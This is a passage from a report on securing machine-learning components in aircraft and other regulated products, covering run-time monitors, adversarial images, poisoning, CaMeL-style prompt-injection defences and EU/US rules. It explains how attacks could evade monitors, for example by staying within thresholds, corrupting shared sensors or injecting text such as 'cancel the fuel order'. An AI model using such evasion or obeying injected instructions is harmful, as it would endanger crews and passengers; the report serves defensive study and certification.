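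The threshold has to leave enough time for all this. Suppose the aeroplane can drift outwards at 1 metre per second, the monitor and switch take half a second to react, and the recovery function needs three seconds to bring the drift steadily to zero. The aeroplane moves 0.5 metres before the switch and another 1.5 metres after it. If the position measurement can also be wrong by a metre, the threshold can be at most 10 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 7 metres. A tighter threshold is safer but causes more false alarms. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

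The designer must also work out where the protection exists. If *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are the conditions in which each monitor works, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are those in which each recovery function works, then

coverage = (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …).

F3269-21 requires at least one monitor and at least one recovery function to work at the same time. If the monitor needs daylight and the braking manoeuvre needs a dry surface, the system has no protection on a wet afternoon and may not be used then.

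In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain that the supervising parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If bad steering could cause a catastrophe, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must reach level A. The network doesn't have to, although ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

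### What the FAA-funded studies found

NASA and the FAA paid for a comparison of run-time assurance with ordinary development assurance. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applied both methods on paper to the automatic landing function of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Run-time assurance reduced the number of software activities by about 4%, from 880 to 848, or from 1,024 to 983 under a more demanding certification standard. The number of aircraft and system activities stayed at 110.

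That reduction is small and may disappear in practice. Peterson and colleagues counted activities, not hours, and they didn't measure the effort of setting the safety limits, which they expected to be substantial. The larger benefit comes when the developer updates the complex function. Nobody has to verify the monitor again, and the team estimated that an update might need up to seven times fewer activities.

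A lighter review for updates lets a developer retrain the network quickly after somebody finds an attack. However, a poisoned update would get the same lighter review, and the aircraft would then depend on the monitor to contain it.

A later FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes a project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and assessed run-time assurance among other techniques. The report concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in safety assurance and certification, and recommends more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

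### Attacks that a monitor can contain

A monitor can respond to an attack without recognising it. If the taxiing network steers towards the grass, the backup takes over when the aeroplane crosses the 7-metre threshold, whether the cause is a poisoned training set, a painted pattern or an ordinary bug. This is a great advantage over testing the network alone, because engineers no longer have to search every possible picture for the ones that mislead the network.

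The idea has worked in NASA flight tests with small drones, where the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot and could start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot (Ancel, 2024). These tests covered ordinary hazards but not deliberate attacks.

In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulated an attack on a taxiing aeroplane. A network estimated the aeroplane's position from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attacker could change every pixel slightly. The attack made the unprotected aeroplane leave the runway, but with their safety filter it stayed on the runway under attack from the same starting place.

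At each step, the filter uses a verification tool to calculate the range of positions and headings the network might have reported from the unaltered picture. It widens this range by the network's known error and checks the planned steering against the worst case. If the aeroplane could leave the runway in that case, the filter replaces the command. The whole calculation took about 0.03 seconds, and the aeroplane needed a new command every 0.1 seconds.

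Rober and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the aeroplane safe, but only if the attacker changes each pixel by no more than an assumed limit, which a painted pattern could easily exceed. The range of possible positions must also stay fairly small, because if it stretched from one edge of the runway to the other, steering either way could be wrong.

### Wrong answers inside the limits

A monitor detects only the dangers its limits cover. An attacker could make the taxiing system follow the centre line onto the wrong taxiway without coming near the 7-metre threshold. The designer could add a second monitor that compares the aeroplane's position with the cleared route. But if the attacker had corrupted the clearance, for instance with a false radio call, the aeroplane's position would match the false route and the second monitor would miss the attack.

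Limits are even harder to set for a traffic detector. Its normal output is "no traffic" nearly all the time, so the monitor can't distinguish an empty sky from a missed aeroplane by the output alone. The monitor would need another source of data, such as radar or the other aircraft's transponder.

Some monitors therefore examine the image or the network's internal activity for anything unusual. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses runway detection as its test case, points out that these methods come from separate research communities and that each covers only part of the risk.

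### A monitor that depends on the same sensor

If the monitor calculates the distance from the centre line using the same camera as the network, a pattern that shifts the network's estimate by five metres may shift the monitor's too. The aeroplane could then leave the runway while both estimates place it near the middle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, finds that traditional safety monitors often assume such position estimates are reliable. Peterson and colleagues likewise treat all information entering their protected system as trusted.

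ASTM's input manager is meant to handle bad data, and Nagarajan and colleagues insist that the monitor in particular needs protection from it. But consistency checks work best against faults, because a broken sensor's readings tend to disagree with everything else. An attacker can choose false readings that agree. Encrypting or signing the camera's data doesn't help either, because the camera transmits a genuine picture of the painted pattern.

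*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out when a monitor can still function if an attacker corrupts its measurements. The study is about mobile phone networks, but the mathematics applies to other systems of the same general kind. In the simplest case, two sensors measure an aeroplane's distance from the centre line. One reads 2 metres and the other 9. Either the aeroplane is at 2 metres and somebody has corrupted the second sensor, or it's at 9 metres and somebody has corrupted the first. The readings are the same in both cases, so no monitor can tell which is true.

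If three sensors read 2, 2 and 9 and the attacker controls only one of them, the monitor can safely use the 2. More generally, if the attacker may control any *q* sensors, the monitor needs at least 2*q* + 1 direct measurements of the same quantity. Al-Eryani's theorem extends this to systems where sensors measure different things. After any 2*q* sensors are removed, the rest must still determine whether the system is safe. This condition is necessary even when the sensors are noisy, but it guarantees safety only when they are perfectly accurate.

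The three cameras in Paul and colleagues' design would protect against one broken or hacked camera. They would help less against a pattern on the runway, since it may be in view of all three at once and the attacker wouldn't need to hack any of them.

Sensors that the attacker can't influence help much more. In one of Al-Eryani's examples, adding a third trusted counter let the system tolerate corruption of all six corruptible measurements, up from two. On an aeroplane, inertial and wheel speed sensors could do a similar job because neither relies on a view of the runway, but only for a short time because their errors build up.

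If the sensor readings fit more than one position, the monitor can still keep the aeroplane safe by assuming the worst of them. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never triggered the backup, and the system reached almost 53 times its safe limit. A monitor that assumed the worst triggered the backup in time, and the system peaked at 58% of the limit.

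The drawback of a backup is that an attacker can trigger it. One unnecessary stop on a taxiway or one abandoned landing is a minor problem. But if a pattern near a busy runway makes every approaching aeroplane of one type abandon its landing, crews will start to run short of fuel and controllers will have to find somewhere to send them all. The safety assessment therefore has to consider what happens if someone triggers the backup repeatedly and on purpose.

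### Separating networks and limiting commands

Designers can also restrict which systems a manipulated component can reach. They already divide aircraft networks into domains for this reason. The Boeing 787's special conditions in the Federal Register (2007) list three domains, one for flight control and navigation, one for the airline's business and administration, and one for passenger entertainment and internet. ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network, Part 5, Network Domain Characteristics and Interconnection* (2005), an industry specification, also has a fourth for passengers' own devices, and defines each domain by its services, security and the connections it needs.

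A language assistant could sit in the airline's domain and receive the aeroplane's position over a link that carries data in one direction only. An attacker who gained complete control of the assistant would still have no electronic route to the flight controls. New connections can remove this protection, and manufacturers keep adding them. FAA's *Special Conditions* (June 2026) address outside access to the electronic systems of a Boeing 757 that Honeywell is modifying.

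Separation is much less useful for a component that has to control something. The landing network must send its output to the autopilot, and a network barrier cannot block the misleading pattern because it arrives as light through the camera. The designer can instead limit the landing network's commands.

For example, ordinary software could let the landing network shift the flight path sideways by no more than half a metre per second. That prevents a sudden swerve, but an attacker could still move the aeroplane 10 metres over 20 seconds. The designer could also require the aeroplane to stay within 3 metres of the path given by another navigation source. An attacker could then move it at most 3 metres off course, as long as that source is right. But the network could no longer correct errors of more than 3 metres in that source, and a tighter limit would make it less useful still.

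Like the monitor and the switch, these limits are conventional code, which engineers can prove correct. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs.

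This makes it more realistic to prove that an attacker can't crash the monitor or get around the limit on commands. Engineers still have to choose the right limit, because a program can flawlessly apply a 7-metre threshold when the correct figure is 5. Peterson and colleagues suggested investigating formal methods for checking the limits too, but that requires an accurate model of the aircraft as well as correct code.

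### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A language model agent can send messages, look things up and change records, and it often decides its next step after reading a document. An attacker can easily add a step by putting instructions in that document. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design that sets the steps before any model reads the document.

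An airline dispatcher might ask an agent to find the fuel figure in a ground handler's message and send it to the captain. In CaMeL, one model reads only the dispatcher's request and writes a short program to open the message, extract the figure and send it. A second, quarantined model reads the message and extracts the figure, but it can't send anything or call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks this record against rules such as "a figure from an outside message may go to the captain but not into the flight plan".

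If the message also contains the sentence "cancel the fuel order", the second model may well be fooled, but it can't cancel anything, and the first model never receives the sentence. The protection therefore works even if neither model detects the attack. If the rules and the software around the models are correct, the design guarantees that untrusted text can't change the sequence of actions and that data can go only where the rules allow.

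The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and booking travel, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL has particular trouble when the next step depends on what a document says, as in "do whatever the handler asks for in this message", which is also the kind of request an attacker would most like an agent to accept.

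*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) still describes the design as a strong defence. It also distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which leave the task alone but supply wrong content. CaMeL is much stronger against attacks on control flow. An attacker who writes the handler's message can still state the wrong amount of fuel, and the agent will send that figure to the captain as planned. If an assistant only summarises text, an attack on its data flow may be all the attacker needs.

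*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's restricted form of Python makes it hard to analyse programs in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information can flow. The paper proposes making the labels that track data part of the language's type system, so that a computer can find forbidden flows before the program runs. But it considers CaMeL's checks better than only restricting an agent to approved tools. If email is an approved tool, an attacker can still use it to send out private data, whereas CaMeL can also check where the data came from.

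CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does little to prevent jailbreaks. If a mechanic asks for a prohibited shortcut, the first model bases its plan on that request.

A simpler design may be enough for some aviation tasks. A model that processes spoken taxi clearances could output only a fixed form with a runway, a list of taxiways and a holding point. Ordinary software would check that the taxiways connect, then show the route to the pilots for confirmation. An attacker could still get a wrong but valid route onto the form, but couldn't make the model do anything else.

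### Is the pilot a sufficient barrier?

Many of these designs leave the last check to a person. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from the revision of F3269 in which the pilot is the second backup for a learning autopilot and can disengage it or take the controls directly. Pilots are well suited to this role because they can look out of the window, they know things that aren't in any database, and a pattern that fools a network may look to them like odd paint.

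But in ASTM's example of an automatic ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the "unassured function" that needs supervision, because even a licensed pilot may occasionally be disoriented or incapacitated. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and Abate, 2021) describes a student pilot whose instructor was watching from another aircraft and shouting over the radio to recover. An automatic system recovered the aircraft just as the instructor called for the third time.

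People also tend to rely too much on equipment that is nearly always right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. Those without it monitored better. An attacker could exploit this reliance, since the crew may have seen the component work correctly on hundreds of flights.

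There is also little time to react. If an aeroplane rolls along a runway at 60 metres per second and points 3 degrees away from the centre line, it moves sideways at about 3 metres per second. From the middle of a runway 45 metres wide, it reaches the edge in about seven seconds. A pilot who takes three seconds to notice the problem and take the controls has used almost half of that time, and the aeroplane still needs time to respond. A pilot reading a summary of notices before departure has more time, but if the summary omits a runway closure, nothing on the screen prompts them to look for it.

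The pilot may also be absent or less skilled. Paul and colleagues suggest automatic landing as a backup for when pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. If the system were used this way, nobody could correct it. Peterson and colleagues expect air taxi companies to start with highly trained pilots and later use people with little training, who are unlikely to be able to recover the aircraft by hand.

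An applicant who wants credit for the pilot should therefore test crews against actual attacks. Their record with accidental errors isn't enough, because an attacker can choose both the error and the moment. If 30 crews in a simulator all catch a particular attack in time, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of crews who would miss it below about 10%. The share could be higher in real flights, since crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

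## What happens when new attacks appear after certification?

A type certificate approves a fixed design, but attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as the aircraft flies. Even if a crew catches every attack in a simulator, or a network resists every printed pattern, those tests include only attacks that somebody had already thought of. EASA warns in its concept paper that the initial protection of an ML application "may degrade more rapidly" than that of standard aviation technology.

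Conventional protection also weakens as attacks improve, but engineers can often leave a large margin, such as a long encryption key. An ML component has no such margin, because a better program for finding attacks may quickly find a weakness the model has had since training. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 resisted one automated attacker well but did not resist a longer-trained version of that attacker well.

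### Watching a design in service

Under Part 21, the EU's rules on aircraft design and production, the manufacturer must collect and analyse reports from aircraft in service, and investigate and report anything that may be unsafe. If EASA finds an unsafe condition, it decides what action is necessary and by when. It then issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order covering the affected aircraft.

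Under AMC 20-42, EASA also expects the manufacturer to consider whether a reported event was deliberate and to assess threats that nobody foresaw at certification. The manufacturer therefore has to assess a published attack even if nobody has used it on an aircraft yet. If a new threat is unacceptable, the manufacturer must tell operators and the authority how to reduce the risk.

For ML components, the concept paper also includes objectives for applicants to decide in advance which data to record in service and which values should cause concern (SA-02 and SA-03). This works well for gradual problems, such as a change in the conditions the cameras record, but an attack on a few flights can have almost no effect on an average. If an attacker shifts a landing network's estimate by 8 metres on three landings out of 10,000, the average error rises by only about 2.4 millimetres. The manufacturer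 would do better to examine the largest errors one by one.

Two industry standards describe the work in more detail. EUROCAE's *Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness* (2020), or ED-204A, begins where the certification standards stop, after the authority has issued the type certificate. According to GlobalSpec, an organisation that subcontracts any of this work remains responsible for the aircraft's information security. EUROCAE's *ED-206* (2022) covers how manufacturers, suppliers and operators identify, report and respond to security events. EUROCAE plans a new edition for March 2027, according to its *WG-72 SG-3* page.

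### The EU's Part-IS rules

Part-IS requires aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. It consists of two regulations, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), which apply to different parts of the industry.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | Operators of the affected aircraft | A stated action by a stated deadline |
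| ED-204A / DO-355A | Guidance, not binding in itself | Security in operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning |
| ED-206 / DO-392 | Guidance, not binding in itself | Identifying, reporting and responding to security events |
| Part-IS, delegated regulation | Design and production organisations, airport operators and apron managers, since 16 October 2025 | A system for managing information security risks, with duties to detect, report and recover from incidents |
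| Part-IS, implementing regulation | Airlines, maintenance and training organisations, air traffic services and aviation authorities, since 22 February 2026 | Largely the same duties |

Part-IS exempts organisations that deal only with certain light aircraft. *Introduction to Part-IS* (Bandieri and Martini, 2025) says that it also applies to foreign organisations with an EASA approval. But foreign airlines that only fly to Europe are exempt as operators, according to EASA's FAQ, *Information Security (Part-IS)*. Two airlines could therefore fly the same model of aeroplane, with the same ML component, to the same airport, and only one would have to report an attack under Part-IS.

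An organisation must update its risk assessment whenever the knowledge behind it changes. If somebody publishes a program that finds misleading patterns, that alone is a reason to reassess, even though the aeroplane has not changed.

Part-IS may also cover attacks that the certification rule probably leaves out, such as the painted pattern beside a runway. EASA says Part-IS deliberately uses "information security" instead of "cybersecurity" to include analogue threats. A manufacturer that left the pattern out of its certification assessment might still have to manage the risk under Part-IS.

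An organisation must notify its authority as soon as it learns of an incident or vulnerability that poses a significant risk to aviation safety. It must send a report within 72 hours, barring exceptional circumstances, and a follow-up report once it has worked out what to do. If the problem affects an aircraft, it must also send these reports to the company that holds the design approval. The European Commission requires organisations to address unacceptable risks "in a timely manner" but sets no comparable deadline for fixing the problem.

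Many organisations are still building these systems. They needed the basic roles and procedures in place when the rules began to apply, but *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, says they have another 18 months from February 2026, until August 2027, to reach full compliance. Fines can reach 4% of annual turnover.

### A new attack on a certified network

In a hypothetical case, EASA has certified a landing guidance network whose worst failure would be classed as major, so its software is at level C. Researchers buy a second-hand unit and find a pattern that shifts the reported runway position 8 metres to one side. They publish the pattern and the program they used to find it.

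An airline reads the paper and reports the vulnerability to its authority and the manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers then reassess the risk and decide that it is no longer acceptable. The possible harm is the same, but an attack that used to require an expert and months of preparation now requires a download and some paint.

A new attack doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to get approval for a design change, because the design hasn't changed. Once the manufacturer proposes a response, it must analyse how that response affects the existing security case. EUROCAE added a questionnaire to ED-202B for this change impact analysis. The manufacturer must also classify the change as minor or major. A major change needs EASA's approval, while an approved design organisation can usually approve a minor one itself. The table applies the guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* to three possible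 responses, but EASA could decide differently in a real project.

| Response | Likely classification | Earlier evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict when crews may use the network | Minor if the new limit is inside limits already certified; normally major if a directive imposes it | All the evidence about the network |
| Filter the pictures before the network receives them | Major if it needs a new method of compliance or changes what pilots see or do | Evidence about the network alone, but not about the whole system |
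| Retrain the network | Probably major | Very little of the evidence about the network's outputs |

Restricting use is the fastest response because it needs no new software, but a restriction works only if it removes something the attacker needs. A ban on using the network in fog would not stop the attack, since the pattern works on a clear day. The manufacturer could instead tell crews to use the network only when two other navigation sources are available to check it, or to switch the network off. Pilots then need to stay in practice at landing without it.

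A filter keeps the function available but can interrupt good approaches. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 5,400 during a three-minute approach. If the filter wrongly rejects one picture in 10,000, and these errors are independent, about 42% of approaches will have at least one false alarm. The designer could make the system wait for several rejections in a row before warning the crew, but would have to check that an attacker can't do serious harm during the wait.

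Attackers will also adapt to the filter, so the manufacturer will want to update it often. Frequent updates could be difficult if the filter protects a cockpit assistant from text arriving over the internet. EASA's *AMC/GM to Part 21* (2020) lists modifying a security control between a more closed network domain and a more open one as an example of a major change. Read literally, this could make every update to the filter a major change.

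The guidance makes an exception for level A and B software, where a code change need not be major if it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. A manufacturer could design the filter similarly, for example with a sensitivity setting from 0 to 100, and test the whole range before certification. EASA does not list this exception for security controls, so the manufacturer would have to get the agency's agreement in advance.

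### Why retraining can undo earlier evidence

A network's weights are parameters too, but a developer can't use the same exception for retraining because nobody can verify the whole range of weights. A setting with 101 possible values can be verified with 101 checks, while a million weights with only ten possible values each have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

For level C software, EASA treats a change as major if the code is "deeply changed", for instance when engineers rework it for a new processor. EASA's examples don't mention trained models. Retraining can change every weight without changing any code, so it isn't clear whether it counts as a deep change. But a change is also major if it needs a considerable amount of new evidence, and retraining usually does.

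When engineers retrain a network, they have to redo any proof that it resists small changes to a picture, because the proof depends on the network's weights. They also have to restart the count of landing approaches tested without a failure.

Better average results can also hide new errors. Suppose the old network gets 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 9,920. The new network might have fixed 20 errors and added none, or fixed all 100 and added 80. Testers should compare the two networks picture by picture and repeat the search for attacks against the new network. They should also retry attacks that failed against the old network, because they may succeed against the new one.

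The evidence about other parts of the aircraft can remain valid, including that for an independent run-time monitor, provided the new attack doesn't also work against the monitor.

Retraining also gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. Part-IS reduces this risk a little by requiring an organisation to establish the identity and trustworthiness of staff with access to the systems and data that the regulation covers. But an urgent retraining may rely on new pictures from outside sources, and the manufacturer will have less time to check them.

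### When another company supplies the model

A manufacturer that bought its model may not be able to retrain it properly without the original training data. Its engineers can train the model further on their own examples, but they can't search the original data for poisoned examples or retrain from scratch with those removed. Part-IS requires organisations to keep records of identified risks and reported vulnerabilities for at least five years. An aircraft may fly for 30 years, so the manufacturer should settle by contract who keeps the training data and for how long.

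Companies that develop AI models are not on the list of organisations that must follow Part-IS. EASA says a manufacturer can manage the risk from such a supplier with its own controls or with a contract that requires the supplier to apply controls. The manufacturer must also require contractors to report security events that could expose it to risks that affect safety. A manufacturer that downloads a free model from the internet may have no contract with anyone, in which case its engineers will have to look for newly published attacks themselves.

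The 72-hour limit doesn't solve this problem, because it runs from when the organisation itself learns of the vulnerability. A supplier outside Part-IS could know about a flaw for three months before telling the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would still be on time if it reported the flaw three days later. The rules are stricter in the other direction, because a manufacturer that finds a serious flaw in a system it uses has to report it to the organisation that designed the system.

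Suppliers also replace their models much faster than airlines replace aeroplanes. If the manufacturer has its own copy of a model, the copy will keep working after the supplier retires that model, but the supplier may stop testing it against new attacks. If the aircraft uses a model on the supplier's computers, the assistant may stop working, or the airline may have to accept a newer model that the original certification evidence doesn't cover.

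A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can also change it without telling the airline, and crews would then be using a version that nobody had approved. Even a small change matters, like the changed default setting that misled Gray Swan's testers. A contract can prohibit changes without notice, but the airline can't easily check that the supplier complies. It can compare the digital fingerprint of a model stored on the aircraft with that of the approved version, but for a remote model it can only send test questions and compare the answers.

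### How fast do manufacturers need to respond?

Ordinary software gives an idea of how quickly flaws can accumulate. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. That is an average of more than 300 a day, or over 900 in the 72 hours that Part-IS allows for filing one report. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

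Developers have not fixed flaws as quickly as AI has found them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

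Most of these flaws have nothing to do with aircraft, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. But an aircraft manufacturer has to work out which flaws affect its products, including the software that runs an ML component. If similar tools become equally good at finding attacks on trained models, repairs will probably take longer because they may require retraining.

Approval also takes time. An application to change the design of a large aeroplane stays valid for five years, which suggests how long some changes take. A manufacturer could avoid much of this delay if the original approval included a restricted mode in which the crew can land safely with the ML component switched off. When a new attack appears, the manufacturer could tell airlines the same day to use that mode, then take the months needed to retrain and test the network.

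## How do cars, medical devices and machinery handle the same problem?

Cars, medical devices and industrial machines also contain ML components that someone might attack. US medical device regulators have gone furthest in naming attacks on ML, but their list is still in a draft. The rules for cars require an outside authority to test a vehicle's security, but don't mention ML. The industries differ in whether their rules treat attack as a hazard in its own right, whether they name attacks on ML, what evidence they require, and who checks it.

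### Cars

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a car. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The United States doesn't use it, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

Under the regulation, an authority first audits the carmaker's procedures for finding, assessing and fixing security risks. If the procedures are good enough, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority then approves each type of vehicle. The carmaker must assess the risks to that type exhaustively and test its protections, and the authority or a laboratory it appoints also tests a vehicle. The carmaker must then report at least once a year on the attacks it has detected.

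An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider. One is false satellite navigation signals, which an aircraft manufacturer may leave out if it treats GPS as trusted. Another is tampering with what a sensor measures, for instance by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex doesn't name poisoning or evasion, but the carmaker must also consider "any other relevant risk".

Carmakers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for the risk assessment. Engineers rate how feasible each attack is, much as they do under ED-203A. ISO/SAE 21434 also has optional assurance levels that resemble aviation's SALs.

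A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to ISO (2024), it addresses dangerous behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An output insufficiency is roughly a wrong or inadequate answer from a model running as designed. ISO's description of its scope does not mention deliberate attack.

Suppose someone puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign, and a car's neural network reads the sign as a speed limit. A security engineer using ISO/SAE 21434 looks for assets whose confidentiality, integrity or availability an attacker could damage. The camera is working, its data arrives unaltered and the network has its approved weights, so the engineer might conclude that no asset has been compromised.

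A safety engineer would count the misread sign as an output insufficiency, whoever put the sticker there, but might badly underestimate how often such misreadings will happen. If one sign in a million has accidental damage that misleads the network, a car that passes 100 signs a day will pass one about every 27 years. But somebody who puts the right sticker on a sign at a busy junction could mislead thousands of cars in a day.

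Regulation 155 gives good reason to treat the sticker as a security problem, because its magnet example shows that an attack can be physical. CS 25.1319, by contrast, probably excludes a painted pattern beside a runway. But Regulation 155 doesn't specify how to test a network against such stickers, so a carmaker's safety and security teams could each assume that the other had done the testing.

### Medical devices

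In the United States, security has been a legal condition for selling many medical devices since March 2023. The law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. A company applying to sell a "cyber device" must do three main things:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
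- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches, as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including any from other suppliers.

A cyber device must contain software, be able to connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. This definition leaves out devices that have ML components but can't connect to the internet, even though an attacker could still mislead their neural networks. For example, someone could alter a scan before a doctor loads it from a USB stick.

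The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, applies even to devices with no network connection. Its security objectives explicitly include devices that contain AI. The FDA tells manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a "reasonably foreseeable" way for a device to fail. The FAA's safety guidance, by contrast, excludes sabotage from the events an analyst must consider.

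The difference partly reflects each sector's experience of cyberattacks. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere, while GAO found no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics.

#### The FDA's list of attacks on ML

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA names seven threats. Four are data poisoning, evasion, leaks of training or patient data, and stealing a model or working out details about it. The other three, overfitting, bias and performance drift, can also arise by accident. An attacker could cause drift by shifting the input data gradually, so that no single change looks suspicious.

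The company has to explain why its security testing suits the risks from the model. The FDA expects at least penetration testing and fuzzing with malformed inputs, but neither necessarily includes a search for inputs that mislead the model. A scan that an attacker has altered slightly is still a valid file, so a fuzzer that sends malformed files may never try anything like it, and penetration testers may concentrate on passwords and network ports. An FDA reviewer could still ask for a search for misleading inputs, but the draft doesn't list one among the minimum tests.

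The suggested protections have a similar weakness. The FDA recommends checking that inputs follow expected patterns to counter evasion, but an attacker's scan may well pass this check. It also recommends adversarial training and tells companies to explain how they manage any resulting loss of accuracy, but it doesn't require a specific level of resistance.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has now made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

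The draft already seems to affect the questions companies have to answer. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about ML devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some questions concerned products whose only connection was a single USB port. The FDA has also recognised a 2025 report on ML security from AAMI, a medical technology standards body.

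#### Language models in medical devices

Prompt injection isn't among the seven threats. The FDA raises it in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October.

According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA proposes ten kinds of benchmark test. One checks whether a device stays within its permitted role when users try to manipulate it, someone attempts prompt injection, or a long conversation drifts off topic. A device also fails if it refuses too many legitimate requests, which is sensible because a device that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless.

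The company would have to test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it. Results for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

The FDA also wants to judge how far a device directs its user by substance rather than wording. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less of an instruction. Aviation companies similarly argue that the pilot remains the decision-maker, and an authority could examine the substance of that claim too.

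Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol in the device governs the medical part, under a clinician's supervision. That design should limit what an attacker can achieve by manipulating the model, much as a fixed form would for a model that processes taxi clearances.

Formal rules could take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its key guidance only years later.

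### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive in January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption. Under the same requirement, called "protection against corruption", the machine must also record evidence of any change to that software, authorised or not. Under a separate requirement, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks call for it.

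These requirements cover some attacks on ML better than others. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a warehouse forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The failure in their example is accidental, but an attacker could cause it by replacing the network's weights, which would clearly be corruption of safety-critical software. If the attacker instead got a worker to wear a jacket with a pattern that made the network miss them, the software and data would be intact. The manufacturer would have to consider the jacket under the requirement on malicious attempts, and could dispute whether it was foreseeable.

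For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. An independent body must check certain products, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It isn't clear that that category includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training, although an attacker can mislead such a network too.

The AI Act would have added specific requirements on cybersecurity and data for machinery. But in the Digital Omnibus, agreed in May 2026, the EU removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Machinery is now in a similar position to aviation, where the Act's requirements also have to be applied through aviation's own regulations.

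Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, say that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations in the meantime. That is fair for poisoning and evasion, which the regulation doesn't name, but it already requires manufacturers to protect against malicious interference and, for self-evolving systems, to keep records of safety decisions. Manufacturers can also use standards written for the AI Act during the transition, though Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

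### The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

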